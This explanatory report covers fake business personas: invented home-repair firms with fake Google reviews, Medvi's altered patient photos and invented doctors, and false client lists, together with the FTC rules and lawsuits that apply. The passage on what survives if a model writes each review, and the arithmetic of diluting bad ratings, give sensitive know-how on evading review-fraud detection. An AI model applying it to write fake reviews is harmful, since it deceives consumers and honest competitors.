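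Other evidence came from account records that ordinary readers cannot see. Ten of the accounts that posted reviews used email addresses from a university in Thailand, and another ten used addresses from a university in Kenya. Quakertown Vent and Duct Cleaning, supposedly in Pennsylvania, had 42 reviews in December 2023, 16 of them from accounts with addresses in Peru, Thailand or Kenya. The company's own app had 142 reviews in Google's app store. The FTC alleges that 61 of these, all five-star, came from accounts apparently created in the same month, 12 of them from a single internet address. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Complaint*, filed in a parallel suit under state law, instead describes the 61 as coming from accounts that seem to have posted from the same place.

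According to both sets of plaintiffs, the defendants have admitted using outside parties, including search engine optimisation firms, to write, change or remove reviews on Google, and knowing that some reviews were "not legitimately produced by customers". The FTC also alleges that Bernath and his family posted fake reviews themselves.

Identifying the company took less forensic work than identifying the reviewers. Ross Edmondson, an engineer in Sugar Land, bought a membership from Horton Electrical in 2022, but the electrician he was waiting for never came. His emailed receipt named Premium Home Service. Edmondson told KARE 11 that he set up a website about the company, and that former customers and insiders began sending him information. Ryan Reagan, a former manager at the Philippine call centre, gave the station company data that he said he had already given to the FTC.

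### What would survive if a model wrote each review

The complaint does not mention AI. In the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General sues Illinois-based home services broker for deceiving homeowners* (2026), Attorney General Keith Ellison calls the company's method "distinctly modern" and the con one of the oldest. ChatGPT had been available for over a year by January 2024, so Lance Smith's stock phrases could have come from a chatbot given the same prompt 29 times. They could also have come from a person swapping firm names in a template, and the plaintiffs do not say which.

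The table shows what would happen to each piece of evidence if an operator asked a current model for a new review each time, varying the customer, the fault and the tone.

| Trace | Who could see it | With a fresh review each time |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical wording | Anyone who read several listings | Gone, if the prompts vary |
| Lance Smith hiring electricians in Massachusetts, Minnesota and Texas within weeks | Anyone who compared his reviews | Remains until the operator gets more accounts |
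| A reply that thanks "James" | Anyone | Gone, if the model reads the review before replying |
| Stolen photographs | Anyone who ran an image search, or the people pictured | Gone, if the operator generates new faces |
| University email addresses in Thailand and Kenya | Google, and investigators with the account records | Remains |
| Accounts created together or at one internet address | Google, and investigators with the account records | Remains |
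| No such customer in the company's database | The company, and investigators with its records | Remains, unless the company falsifies the database |
| A donut shop at the address | Anyone who goes there | Remains |
| "Premium Home Service" on the receipt | The customer and the bank | Remains |

An operator with a language model and an image generator could therefore remove nearly everything in the reviews themselves that might make a reader suspicious. The evidence in account records would remain, because a model that writes a customer's praise does not supply the customer's Google account. Lance Smith's 29 reviews all came from one account, probably because reusing it was easier than getting 29 accounts.

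The four katie bug reviews vary more in wording than Lance Smith's, but they are still unconvincing because none names the firm or describes the fault. In one, she is impressed by "a heating and furnace repair service". A current model could easily add details such as a noisy boiler and a named technician, and a reader would then have to check whether the technician existed.

### How many fakes it takes to hide a bad firm

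The FTC describes the fake reviews as a way of diluting real one-star reviews from unhappy customers. The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a firm has *k* real reviews averaging *r* stars and wants to show an average of *t*. If *n* is the number of five-star fakes it needs, then:

(*kr* + 5*n*) / (*k* + *n*) = *t*, which gives *n* = *k*(*t* − *r*) / (5 − *t*)

A firm with ten real reviews averaging 1.5 stars would need 78 five-star fakes to reach 4.6, the rating of an invented firm that one customer in Washington State hired. The fakes would add 390 stars to the original 15, for an average of just over 4.6 across 88 reviews. If the site rounds to one decimal place, 68 fakes are enough. The number needed rises steeply near the top of the scale, from 25 for an average of 4.0 to 340 for 4.9.

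To stay at 4.6, the firm then needs nine more five-star reviews for every further one-star review. The FTC quotes a customer who posted a negative review so that it would appear at the top of the page. A handful of new five-star reviews then appeared above it, too few to restore the average but enough to push her warning down the page.

Duncan Heating & Air Conditioning in Oak Park, Illinois, had 19 one-star reviews and 45 raves, according to the Chicago Sun-Times. If the raves were all five-star, the average was 3.8. Duncan would have needed 12 more five-star reviews to reach 4.0, or 126 more to reach 4.6. One of the company's customers said he probably would not have hired a firm rated below 4.0.

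Starting again under a new name, as ghost-store operators do, is cheaper than diluting real reviews. Ramseys Electric Company had no real reviews, so it needed only two reviews for a perfect score.

Diluting the reviews on 1,000 listings with 78 fakes each takes 78,000 reviews. The text would have cost a little over $2 at 2024 prices. If each account posted 29 times, as Lance Smith's did, the operator would need about 2,700 accounts, and each would show the pattern that exposed Lance Smith. Posting one review per account would avoid that pattern but require 78,000 accounts.

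### What Google caught and missed

Some of the listings that KARE 11 investigated belonged to real firms, and the reviews on them were genuine. Jeff Arney had run Arney Plumbing in Cottage Grove, Minnesota, for 14 years when somebody changed the phone number on his Google listing. His photographs and five-star reviews stayed, including a review by a KARE 11 reporter who had hired him. The station followed credit card charges to customers who thought they were calling Arney, and these led it to Premium Home Service. The company did not respond to the station's repeated requests for an interview.

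Mark Lanterman, a computer forensics specialist, told KARE 11 that it was easy to change another company's Google listing. Small firms often leave their listings unclaimed, and anyone can claim to own the company, log in and edit the details. Mike Steigen, who cleans furnaces and ducts in Woodbury, Minnesota, lost weeks of work before he got Google to restore his phone number. After KARE 11 contacted Google about Arney, Google reversed the changes, suspended the accounts involved and said it was always adding new protections.

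Google therefore acted on particular listings when a victim or a reporter pointed them out, but there is less evidence that it looked for the rest. On 2 October 2025, 20 months after the FTC first demanded information from Premium Home Service, a search for an electrician in Lockhart, Florida, still returned Maxx Electrical, which the FTC identifies as another of the invented firms. Sign-up addresses, creation dates and internet addresses helped to expose the fake accounts, and a platform holds that kind of data from the start.

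Google is not a defendant. Several groups that commented on the draft Reviews Rule wanted it to impose duties on review platforms, but the commissioners replied in the FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) that such duties were beyond the rule's scope. The final text exempts businesses that merely host reviews, and FTC staff have confirmed that these businesses need not investigate whether the reviews are fake.

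### What the Reviews Rule bans

The rule took effect on 21 October 2024. The FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025) reproduces its full text, which has eight main prohibitions.

| Provision | What it bans | What the business must have known |
|---|---|---|
| 465.2(a) | Writing, creating or selling a review or testimonial that misrepresents whether the reviewer exists, used the product or had the experience described | No test stated |
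| 465.2(b) | Buying such a review, or spreading such a testimonial | Knew or should have known that it was false |
| 465.2(c) | Getting such a review from managers, employees, agents or close relatives for posting on another site | Knew or should have known that it was false |
| 465.4 | Paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative | No test stated |
| 465.5 | Reviews and testimonials by insiders who do not disclose their connection | Varies with who wrote it and who asked for it |
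| 465.6 | Presenting a review site or organisation that the business controls as independent | No test stated |
| 465.7 | Suppressing bad reviews with groundless legal threats, physical threats or false public accusations, or passing off a filtered selection as most or all of the reviews | For accusations, knowledge or recklessness |
| 465.8 | Selling or buying fake followers, likes, comments and similar signs of influence | Knew or should have known that they were fake |

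Section 465.3 is empty because, before issuing the final rule, the FTC dropped a proposed ban on sellers moving reviews of one product to a substantially different one.

Under the "should have known" test, a business that pays an agency for reviews cannot escape liability by choosing not to find out how they were made. FTC staff give examples of warning signs, such as reviews that appear too soon after purchase to reflect real use, arrive in unusually large numbers, or describe the wrong product. A business has no general duty to check each review, but it can be liable if it ignores signs like these. A search engine optimisation firm that writes and sells fake reviews is directly liable under 465.2(a).

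To face penalties, the business must also have known that its conduct was deceptive and that the rule prohibited it, or the circumstances must allow a court to fairly infer that it did. A violator without that knowledge still has to compensate customers for the harm.

In their December 2025 letter, FTC staff put the maximum penalty at $53,088 per violation, up from almost $52,000 when the rule took effect. The FTC quoted the same figure in April 2026 for breaches of its orders, so the amount does not seem to have risen for 2026. If a court counted each fake as one violation, the 78 fakes in the worked example could bring a penalty of up to about $4.1 million, though the court could impose much less.

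The FTC wanted the rule largely because of *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that the agency could not use one of its main powers to recover money for customers. Without a specific rule, the FTC has to win an administrative order, then prove in federal court that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. With the rule, it can seek refunds and penalties in a single lawsuit, as it explained when it issued the final text.

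The same document confirms that the rule covers AI-generated reviews. The prohibitions apply to false claims about the reviewer, whatever tool wrote the review. A review from an invented customer breaks the rule even if a person wrote it, while a real customer who asks a chatbot to tidy up an honest account of a repair makes none of the misrepresentations covered by 465.2. According to FTC staff, companies may also use AI avatars in advertising unless the testimonial behind the avatar is fake or false, although an avatar could still be deceptive under the broader law.

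The rule covers only part of a business persona and does not ban invented addresses, engineers or company names. It would also be a poor fit for the hijacked Arney listing, because Arney's reviews were genuine. The FTC's separate Impersonation Rule, which bans posing as a real business, seems to fit that case better, but the plaintiffs did not invoke it.

### Reviews older than the rule

Every review the plaintiffs give a date for is older than the rule. Lance Smith and katie bug posted around January 2024, and the Quakertown figures are from December 2023. The FTC deals with this by pleading the fake reviews twice.

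Count III relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. It can cover the whole period since 2018, but the plaintiffs do not seek civil penalties under it. Count IV alleges violations of the Reviews Rule "in numerous instances" but identifies no particular review. Only one paragraph links the older examples to the new rule. It alleges that the defendants have continued to write and buy fake reviews since receiving the FTC's demand for information on or about 6 February 2024. Reviews from the eight months after that would still predate the rule taking effect, so the government will need later ones to win penalties on this count.

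Old fake reviews that are still online may not help the government. Section 465.2 prohibits writing, creating, selling, buying and procuring fake reviews, which are all one-time acts. It also prohibits spreading fake testimonials, but not fake reviews. FTC staff say that a review a business paid for also counts as a testimonial, which might give the government an argument about paid fakes that the company has left online.

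Another count offers a way round the problem through the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a financial privacy law in force since 1999. The Act prohibits using false statements to get account details from bank customers, and it also carries civil penalties. The FTC alleges that the defendants broke it whenever they took a card number after posing as a local firm or presenting invented reviews as genuine. If a court accepts this argument, a fake review from January 2024 could lead to a penalty, provided that a customer relied on it and then gave the defendants a card number.

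Illinois has an even simpler claim under a state law that requires home-repair businesses to use their real names or registered trading names. The attorney general lists ten names, including Levine Heating and Horton Electric Service, that do not appear in the state's register. He can prove this with certificates from the register, without establishing who Lance Smith was. Illinois is also seeking $50,000 for each deceptive act and a further $50,000 for each one committed with intent to defraud.

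### Enforcement so far

According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the FTC had alleged a violation of the Reviews Rule in only one lawsuit by the end of 2025. That case, against Growth Cave, was mainly about false earnings claims, but the FTC also alleged that the company used testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for it.

On 22 December 2025, FTC staff sent warning letters to ten companies, which the agency did not name. The FTC published a template of the letter with a space for describing each company's conduct. The example given there is a business that pays employees for getting five-star reviews from friends and family, and obtains reviews from people who were never customers. Staff told recipients to stop any violations, try to have suspect reviews removed from other sites, and reply within five business days. Staff also said they had made no formal finding.

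The first 2026 case concerned TruHeight, a brand of supplements that supposedly made children and teenagers taller. In April the FTC alleged that, until at least November 2024, the company's website had several thousand five-star reviews that its own employees had written as if they were customers. The company had also offered free or discounted products in return for five-star reviews. In one testimonial, an employee claimed a twelve-inch growth spurt in six months, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

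The FTC also alleged that bots ran fake profiles that looked like real users and posted software-generated comments on TruHeight's Facebook and Instagram pages. The agency did not say in its announcement what the software was or whether it used generative AI. This makes little difference under 465.8, because the definition of fake indicators of influence includes comments generated by bots.

The rule had been in force for only a few weeks by November 2024, the latest date in the FTC's public account of TruHeight's staff-written reviews. TruHeight and its two owners settled, so no court decided how many of the reviews fell within the rule. The FTC later finalised an order with a $4 million judgment. The company and its owners cannot afford the full amount, so the FTC will suspend most of it once they have paid $750,000. The order bars them from using fake reviews or buying positive ones.

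The Premium Home Service case followed in May. Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* treats it as a sign that the FTC is stepping up enforcement. The case is a harder test of the rule than TruHeight because the defendants have not settled and the government must connect reviews from foreign accounts to a company that says outside parties supplied some of them. Suing Bernath as well as his company makes it harder for him to escape a judgment by closing the business, and Meador has promised to keep pushing for individual liability and civil penalties in cases like this.

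FTC staff confirm that the rule gives private parties, including rivals who lose work to invented firms, no right to sue. By the time Arney approached KARE 11, his billable hours had fallen from about 60 a week to four, and he had laid off an employee. Google corrected his listing, but he closed the business anyway.

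## Medvi and the reported use of invented patients, doctors and press logos

Unlike the ghost stores, Medvi has an owner who gives interviews. Matthew Gallagher, an entrepreneur in Los Angeles, uses the company to sell weight-loss drugs online. On 2 April 2026 the New York Times profiled Medvi as an example of what one person can build with AI. The newspaper, which had access to Medvi's accounts, reported projected sales of $1.8 billion for 2026. Moneywise's *A $1.8 billion AI startup with just 2 employees* put sales in 2025, the company's first full year, at $401 million.

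Medvi mainly sells compounded GLP-1 drugs. GLP-1 drugs, such as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitate a hormone that curbs appetite, and compounded versions are mixed by a pharmacy without approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Gallagher told the newspaper he had built the company with ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the image and video generators Midjourney and Runway. Two outside firms, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. Medvi's only employees were Gallagher and his brother Elliot, though it also used contract engineers and agencies. Medvi itself therefore did largely marketing, and reporters found people in that marketing who seem not to exist.

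### Patients with other people's bodies

In May 2025 Medvi's website showed before-and-after photographs of three customers who had supposedly lost a lot of weight, with the caption "Photos, testimonials and results are from MEDVi patients." Dupré, writing for the technology site Futurism in *This Sleazy GLP-1 Prescription Site Is Using Deepfaked "Before-and-After" Photos*, reported that the photographs came from elsewhere on the web, and that the smiling people in sportswear higher up the page looked entirely AI-generated.

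According to the website, "Michael P" had lost 48 pounds in five months. Dupré found the original pictures on Reddit, where a man had posted them to show how he changed in 2016 and 2017 after he stopped drinking. Someone had kept his body and replaced his face, apparently with AI. The pictures of "Sandra K" came from a 2021 Newsweek article, and those of "Melissa C" had circulated for almost a decade. The originals could still be found with an ordinary web search. Dupré noticed that the three patients looked much more lifelike than the generated models, which would make sense if their bodies were real.

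The New York Times acknowledged the altered faces and reported that Gallagher replaced the pictures with photographs of real customers once his brother joined in April 2025 and he had more time. Dupré disputed this in a follow-up for Futurism, *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation*, writing that the altered pictures left the company's homepage only after her report in May. In an archived copy from March 2026, Michael P, Sandra K and Melissa C appeared again with the same names but completely different bodies, and the new Sandra's fingers merged into her phone.

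The second set was harder to expose because generated pictures have no originals to find. Distorted fingers are weak evidence that a picture is generated. The better evidence was that the operator kept the same three customer names but used them with pictures of different people.

### "As seen in"

Medvi's website also had a moving strip of press logos, including those of the New York Times, Bloomberg, Forbes and the health site Healthline. Dupré found one listing in Forbes Health, which gave Medvi 9.4 in a round-up of weight-loss injections, and one article in Us Weekly. Both were affiliate content, which publishers produce outside their normal editorial process and earn money from when readers click the links. She found no coverage in the New York Times or Bloomberg. The Times later wrote that Medvi "had merely advertised there".

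Under US law, an advert can be deceptive even if every word is literally true, because regulators and courts consider the overall impression it leaves on a reasonable customer. Medvi could have argued that the logos were accurate because people had seen it in those places, but a newspaper's logo suggests that a journalist looked into the company, not just that it paid for advertising. Since April 2026, Medvi has had a real New York Times profile to cite.

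### Doctors on the website and doctors in the adverts

The website's staff page listed doctors Medvi said it had partnered with. The doctors were real, and the same group appeared on the website of another drug seller, NuHuman. Dupré contacted each of them and had received one reply by publication, from the osteopathic practitioner Tzvi Doron. He said he had nothing to do with either company and needed the companies to remove him.

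By April 2026 the page showed two physicians from a private practice in Florida that serves the equestrian community. Buntz found that their practices had a connection to CareValidate, so they may have reached Medvi's website through the supplier. He asked both for comment, and Medvi removed them from the page on 10 April.

On 3 April Buntz searched Meta's public advert library for "medvi" and found more than 5,000 active adverts, many of them from apparently invented physicians. "Dr. Robert Whitworth", who promoted an erectile dysfunction drug, had a Facebook page in the category "Entertainment website" and an address in Montana that does not seem to exist. Other adverts came from "Professor Albust Dongledore" and "Dr. Tuckr Carlzyn MD". Several personas recited identical scripts.

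Business Insider published its own investigation on 6 April. According to Buntz's summary, "Dr. Matthew Anderson MD" had an Angolan phone number and a page formerly associated with a gospel musician, and the page of "Dr. Spencer Langford MD" linked to a clothing shop in the Republic of Congo. Some pictures had garbled text or the watermark of Google's AI model Gemini. The advertisers had probably taken over or bought existing pages. AI could generate the faces and text but not an account with a history, which was also true of the reviewers of Premium Home Service's invented firms.

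The figure of 5,000 includes every active advert that matched the company's name, even those without a doctor. Moneywise repeats a claim that more than 800 Facebook accounts in doctors' names promoted Medvi, but traces it only to a social media account. After Business Insider raised the matter with Gallagher, the number of active adverts fell to about 2,800.

### Gallagher's explanation

Gallagher mostly blamed affiliates, outside marketers who are paid for the customers they bring in. He told Business Insider that "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising went through them. He said the company's policy was either to disclose when an actor or AI was playing a doctor or not to use them, and that it worked to take down affiliates' adverts that broke the policy. By his estimate, most of the advertising did not come from affiliates, but nobody has published a breakdown of who placed the doctor adverts.

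His other remarks don't fit this account well. On X he compared the AI doctors to the stock photos of doctors that marketers have always bought. Five days after Buntz's search, Medvi said it had only "recently become aware" of adverts that might show AI-generated practitioners, and that it now prohibited them.

The statement also addressed a warning letter the FDA sent in February 2026. Gallagher said that his company had never received a letter from the FDA. He said that the website named in it, medvi.io, belonged to an affiliate marketing agency whose copy was outdated, and that Medvi's own address was medvi.org. He added that the company had required the agency to remove the material.

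In *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*, Dupré gives several reasons for doubt. The FDA had addressed the letter to Medvi LLC. When Dupré first examined medvi.io in 2025, it had no notice about affiliates and gave a contact address at medvi.org. She asked Medvi when the site had changed hands and who had taken it over, but got no answer. A sale after May 2025 would explain some of this. However, Moneywise reports that Gallagher gave Business Insider a different account, in which the marketer had used Medvi's name without permission.

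When the FDA found fault with medvi.io in December 2025, the homepage of medvi.org showed the same Medvi-branded bottles, so who ran medvi.io matters less than it seems.

### What the FDA objected to

The letter was one of 30 that the FDA sent to telehealth companies on 20 February and made public on 3 March, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*. The FDA objected that pictures on Medvi's site of vials and pill bottles bearing the company's name suggested that Medvi made the drugs, when other companies' pharmacies did. It also objected that phrases such as "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" suggested that the FDA had approved or evaluated them. The agency considered both to be misbranding and warned that it could seize products or seek an injunction. A warning letter carries no fine and is not a court's finding.

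Buntz and Dupré both describe the FDA's letter in detail, and neither mentions any objection in it to the patients, the press logos or the doctors. The FDA said its list of violations was incomplete, so the letter did not clear the rest of the site. The agency regulates what companies say about drugs, and it objected to the vials because they misrepresented who made the medicine. Whether Michael P exists is more a question for the FTC. The FDA sent another 25 letters to telehealth companies on 16 June, and McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA takes aim at misleading claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs* (2026) describes these as also being about drug claims.

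### The NextMed settlement

The FTC had already announced a settlement with a similar company, NextMed, in July 2025. The New York firm sold memberships giving access to clinicians who could prescribe drugs such as Wegovy. The FTC alleged that NextMed had published testimonials from hired people, employees and relatives who had never used its programmes, along with before-and-after photographs of people who were not customers. It also alleged that NextMed had posted fake positive reviews on Trustpilot and offered customers gift cards or refunds to remove bad ones. The announcement does not mention AI, and the methods it describes do not require it.

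The rest of the complaint alleged that NextMed advertised a monthly price, typically $138 or $188, that did not include the drug, the laboratory tests or the consultation, and that it tied customers in for a year. The company and its principals agreed to pay $150,000. At its 2025 rate of sales, Medvi would take in that amount in a little over three hours. The proposed order also barred NextMed and its principals from misrepresenting reviews, and once such an order is final, violations can bring civil penalties. Because NextMed settled, no court tested the allegations.

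In September 2025 the National Consumers League and other groups asked the FTC to investigate Medvi and five other telehealth companies. The FTC sued Hims & Hers, a large telehealth platform, in July 2026, but that case is about sharing health data with advertisers and deceptive billing, according to *US FTC sues Hims & Hers for sending user health info* (Godoy, 2026).

### Which rules fit which fakes

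| Part of the persona | US rule that seems to fit | Penalty for a first offence |
|---|---|---|
| Invented patients | The Reviews Rule, which covers testimonials from customers who do not exist | Up to $53,088 per violation |
| Press logos | Section 5, and possibly the Impersonation Rule if a logo amounts to a false claim of endorsement | Usually none under Section 5; up to $53,088 under the rule |
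| Invented doctors | Section 5 | Usually none |
| Real doctors listed without consent | Section 5, plus the doctor's own claim under state law | Usually none; the doctor may win damages |
| Medvi's name on drug bottles | The ban on misbranded drugs | Seizure or an injunction |

Invented doctors probably fall outside the Reviews Rule because it covers customers and celebrities, and a doctor giving a professional opinion is neither. The FTC explains how Section 5 applies to such doctors in its Endorsement Guides, which it last revised in 2023. The Guides are the agency's interpretation of the law and carry no penalties of their own. The $43,792 per violation that Moneywise cites for them is an old maximum for breaking FTC rules and orders.

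Under the Guides, a person whom an advert presents as an expert must meet two conditions. They must have the qualifications the advert implies, and they must have used that expertise to evaluate the product as thoroughly as others in the field normally would. In one of the FTC's examples, a "doctor" endorses a hearing aid. Viewers will assume this is a medical doctor with substantial experience of hearing, so a doctorate in another subject is not enough. The 2023 revision extended the definition of an endorser to include those who only appear to be people. Dr. Whitworth would therefore fail both conditions, while a real physician whose name a company had borrowed would fail the second.

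### Whether the small print cures it

A notice at the bottom of Medvi's website said that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors" and were not licensed medical professionals. Chester & Claire, the supposed London boutique, had a similar notice in its terms of service.

The best argument for such a notice is that adverts have always used actors. The Endorsement Guides accept this up to a point. A scene of two unnamed shoppers praising a detergent in a supermarket is not an endorsement, because it is obviously fictional. Gallagher's comparison with stock photographs is similarly reasonable for an unnamed model in a white coat, and perhaps nobody believed that Professor Dongledore was real. But an advert that gives a physician's name, medical title and recommendation attributes an opinion to a particular expert, and "Dr. Matthew Anderson MD" is not obviously fictional.

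The notice was also in the wrong place. The FTC expects disclosures to be hard to miss and, online, unavoidable. Somebody who watched Dr. Whitworth on Facebook would have seen the correction only after clicking through and scrolling to the foot of another website, if at all. Under a long-standing rule of US advertising law, a company breaks the law if it wins a customer's attention by deception, even if the customer learns the truth before paying. The words "may be" also do not tell a patient whether the doctor in a given advert is real.

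A clear label on the advert itself would be a much stronger defence, and it would also remove most of the reason for inventing a doctor.

### New York's and California's laws

New York has required that kind of label since June 2026, under a law Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Anyone who produces or creates an advert containing a "synthetic performer" must conspicuously disclose it. The term means a computer-generated figure who seems to be a human performer but is not recognisable as any real one. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one.

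New York's law came too late for the Medvi adverts that reporters found in April, and it would have suited them poorly anyway. It applies only to people who actually know that the performer is synthetic, so a company could blame an affiliate and claim not to have known. It also does not regulate whether the performer's words are true, so an advert with a labelled AI doctor and a false medical claim complies with it but still breaches Section 5.

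California already banned unlicensed people from using titles such as "M.D." to suggest that they could practise. A state law in force since January 2026 lets licensing boards enforce such bans against companies that develop or deploy AI systems whose functions or advertising imply that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The law most clearly applies to a chatbot that introduces itself as a nurse. A generated doctor in a Medvi advert is a harder case, because the advert promotes a drug and OpenLoop's human clinicians decide whether to prescribe it. A board could argue that the video itself gives medical advice through AI, but the law does not make this clear.

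In May 2026, California was debating a more direct ban on deepfakes of doctors, according to Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026). Such a ban would help someone in Doron's position more than a patient who believed in Dr. Whitworth, because Whitworth does not resemble any particular doctor.

### What the platforms carried

The adverts reached patients through Meta, which 35 attorneys general had warned in a December 2025 letter about weight-loss adverts with AI-generated before-and-after pictures and invented spokespeople. Buntz also cites a Reuters report that Meta had projected earning a tenth of its 2024 revenue from adverts for scams and banned goods.

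Silverman (2026), in *The doctors weren't real. The €400 million business was*, describes a larger operation on the same platforms. He and six partner newsrooms traced more than 70 fake doctors and health experts to a network around Kilo grupė, a Lithuanian company that sells diet and health apps and had revenue of €404 million in 2025. One advert cited a gynaecologist named Miranda Harris and led to an article by a second doctor, which quoted an endocrinologist and a neurologist recommending a diet app. All four were invented, so a reader who clicked through to check the advert would have found three more fake experts supporting it. Meta showed the adverts in the investigators' sample more than 400 million times in the European Union in a year. Its spokesman declined to comment on the record and pointed to the company's advertising standards.

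AI-generated endorsers also appear on TikTok. Dupré (2026), in *GLP-1 Apps are Using Sobbing AI-Generated Women To Market Their Products*, reported in October on AI-generated women crying in promotions for weight-loss trackers and other apps. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory* covers a lawsuit in which the supplement company Humann accuses a competitor, Ambrosia Brands, of directing hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and adverts with AI "doctors". Competitors have money and a commercial motive to sue, which most misled customers lack.

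### Who answers for an affiliate

Under the Endorsement Guides, an advertiser can be liable for a deceptive endorsement even when the endorser is not. The FTC expects advertisers to instruct the people who promote their products, monitor them and act when they break the rules. These steps make enforcement less likely but are not a complete defence.

The leading court decision involved another weight-loss seller, LeanSpa. Its affiliates built fake news sites on which invented reporters had tried the products and lost weight. In 2016 a federal appeals court held LeadClick, the company that ran the affiliate network, liable for those sites and upheld an order to pay $11.9 million. LeadClick had not written the pages, but it knew about the deception and had the authority to control the affiliates. By that standard, Gallagher's explanation helps him if he learned of the doctors only in April 2026,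 because he lacked knowledge before then. It also hurts him, because a company that can require affiliates to remove material has some control over them.

California's law on spam email puts less weight on what the company knew. It imposes liability on the business whose product the email advertises, according to *Court Says California's Anti-Spam Statute Doesn't Regulate Affiliate Networks* on Eric Goldman's blog. The plaintiff in *James v. Medvi LLC*, a proposed class action filed on 20 March 2026, is suing under this law after receiving an email headed "This might be the easiest way to start Ozempic", sent from a nonsensical address, with a link that led to a Medvi page. The complaint seeks $1,000 per email for a class of at least 100,000 people, or at least $100 million. Companies can reduce the sum by showing that they had sound procedures against unlawful email, according to Crowell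 & Moring's *Report as Spam?* (2025).

### The other lawsuits

Two further suits accuse Medvi of sending unwanted marketing messages by phone. Medvi failed to appear in the first, *Siuksta v. MEDVi, LLC*, filed in May 2025, and the plaintiff dropped the case after the court noted the default. In the second, Medvi denied sending unlawful texts, according to the newsletter Health API Guy. The newsletter also reports that a third suit sometimes linked to Medvi seems to have named a different company, Medvidi, by mistake.

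None of these cases is about the invented patients. A class action filed in Delaware in November 2025 comes closest to addressing the business persona, though Medvi is not a defendant. The plaintiff, who bought tirzepatide tablets through Medvi, is suing OpenLoop and the pharmacy Triad Rx under racketeering and consumer protection laws. The complaint alleges that digestive enzymes destroy tirzepatide, the ingredient in the injection Zepbound, before a tablet can work. It describes Medvi as one of at least a dozen nearly identical storefronts for OpenLoop, and treats the page introducing "incredible doctors" as part of the marketing scheme. Reports from April 2026 mention no ruling on the merits in this case or in *James*.

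## False client lists and partnership claims

Companies that sell to other companies rely on client lists more than on testimonials from individuals. The organisations on these lists usually exist and reply when contacted, so a client list ought to be the easiest part of a business persona to check.

### Twelve emails about LobbyMatic

LobbyMatic sold what it called an AI automation platform for lobbyists. Screenshots on its website showed a sidebar of "Clients" that included Visa, Toyota and Pfizer, and other screenshots suggested work for Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. 404 Media's *Big Tech 'Clients' of Jacob Wohl's Secret AI Lobbying Firm* reports that six of the twelve organisations shown, including Microsoft, Pfizer and Lockheed Martin, said they were not clients, and several had never heard of the company. The other six did not respond to 404 Media's emails.

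LobbyMatic said the names were part of a mock-up showing how a lobbyist's own clients would appear in the software. Palantir understood the screenshot similarly, but said it had not authorised the use of its name. Made-up names would have worked just as well. Some time after the emails, LobbyMatic removed the screenshots or cropped out the names.

Politico had just revealed that two political activists with convictions for telecom fraud, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, were running LobbyMatic under false names. The company published its blog posts under the name of "Pat Smith", an AI-generated woman, but its client list didn't require generative AI.

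### Who counted as a customer of 11x

11x, a start-up founded in 2022, sells AI agents that find and contact potential buyers for companies. In March 2025 the technology site TechCrunch reported that 11x's website showed logos of firms that were not customers. One was ZoomInfo, whose spokesperson said 11x had no permission to use its logo and that "we are not a customer".

*AI Company Accused of Fraud?*, an article in the finance newsletter OnlyCFO, reviews the accusations against 11x and suggests that the company showed the logos of firms that were only trying its product, failed to get permission, and left logos up after customers left. 11x's chief executive, Hasan Sukkar, admitted that the company did not have good processes for logos.

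Carelessness could explain some of the false client logos. 11x sold one-year contracts that customers could leave after three months, and TechCrunch reported a claim that 70 to 80 percent of customers had left. The company called that figure misleading and said it was now retaining 79 percent. If 70 to 80 percent did leave, most logos on an initially accurate client list would be out of date within a year unless someone removed them. Carelessness is a weaker excuse for displaying a logo that 11x never had permission to use.

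The same ambiguity affected the revenue figures. A $60,000 annual contract that the customer can end after three months guarantees only $15,000, but 11x allegedly counted such contracts in full and kept counting some after the customer had left. This could have misled both business buyers and investors, though two of 11x's venture capital investors, Andreessen Horowitz and Benchmark, publicly supported the company. Andreessen Horowitz, which had led a funding round, also denied that it was planning to sue.

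Sukkar stepped down as chief executive that May, saying that different phases of growth needed different leaders. Tech.eu's *Founder of a16z-backed 11x steps down as CEO* (2025) mentions the logo report as background. Although 11x sells AI, none of the accusations about the logos involves generative AI.

### Lists made for investors

In June 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged Ilit Raz, the founder of the recruitment start-up Joonko, with defrauding investors of at least $21 million. The SEC (2024) alleges that she made false statements about the quantity and quality of Joonko's customers, its revenue and the number of job candidates on its platform. According to GRC Report's *SEC Charges CEO with $21M "AI-Washing" Fraud at Recruiting Startup Joonko*, she allegedly claimed more than 100 customers, including Fortune 500 companies, and made up testimonials from them.

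PYMNTS's *SEC, US Attorney Charge Joonko Founder Ilit Raz With Fraud* reports that when one investor became suspicious, Raz allegedly responded with false bank statements and forged contracts. Every document came from the company under suspicion, so none was independent evidence. The affair became public about a year before the charges, according to Globes' *US authorities file charges against Joonko founder Ilit Raz*. Prosecutors also charged Raz with securities fraud and wire fraud.

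Joonko said it used AI to match employers with candidates from under-represented groups, so lawyers discuss the case as "AI washing", meaning exaggerated claims about AI. *AI Washing Enforcement Continues, Highlighting Risks to Companies and Investors*, by Rhinesmith, Marcus and colleagues, describes the case as extending the SEC's campaign against such claims to private companies. But the lies in the charges are mostly about customers and money, and a company that didn't sell AI could have told them too.

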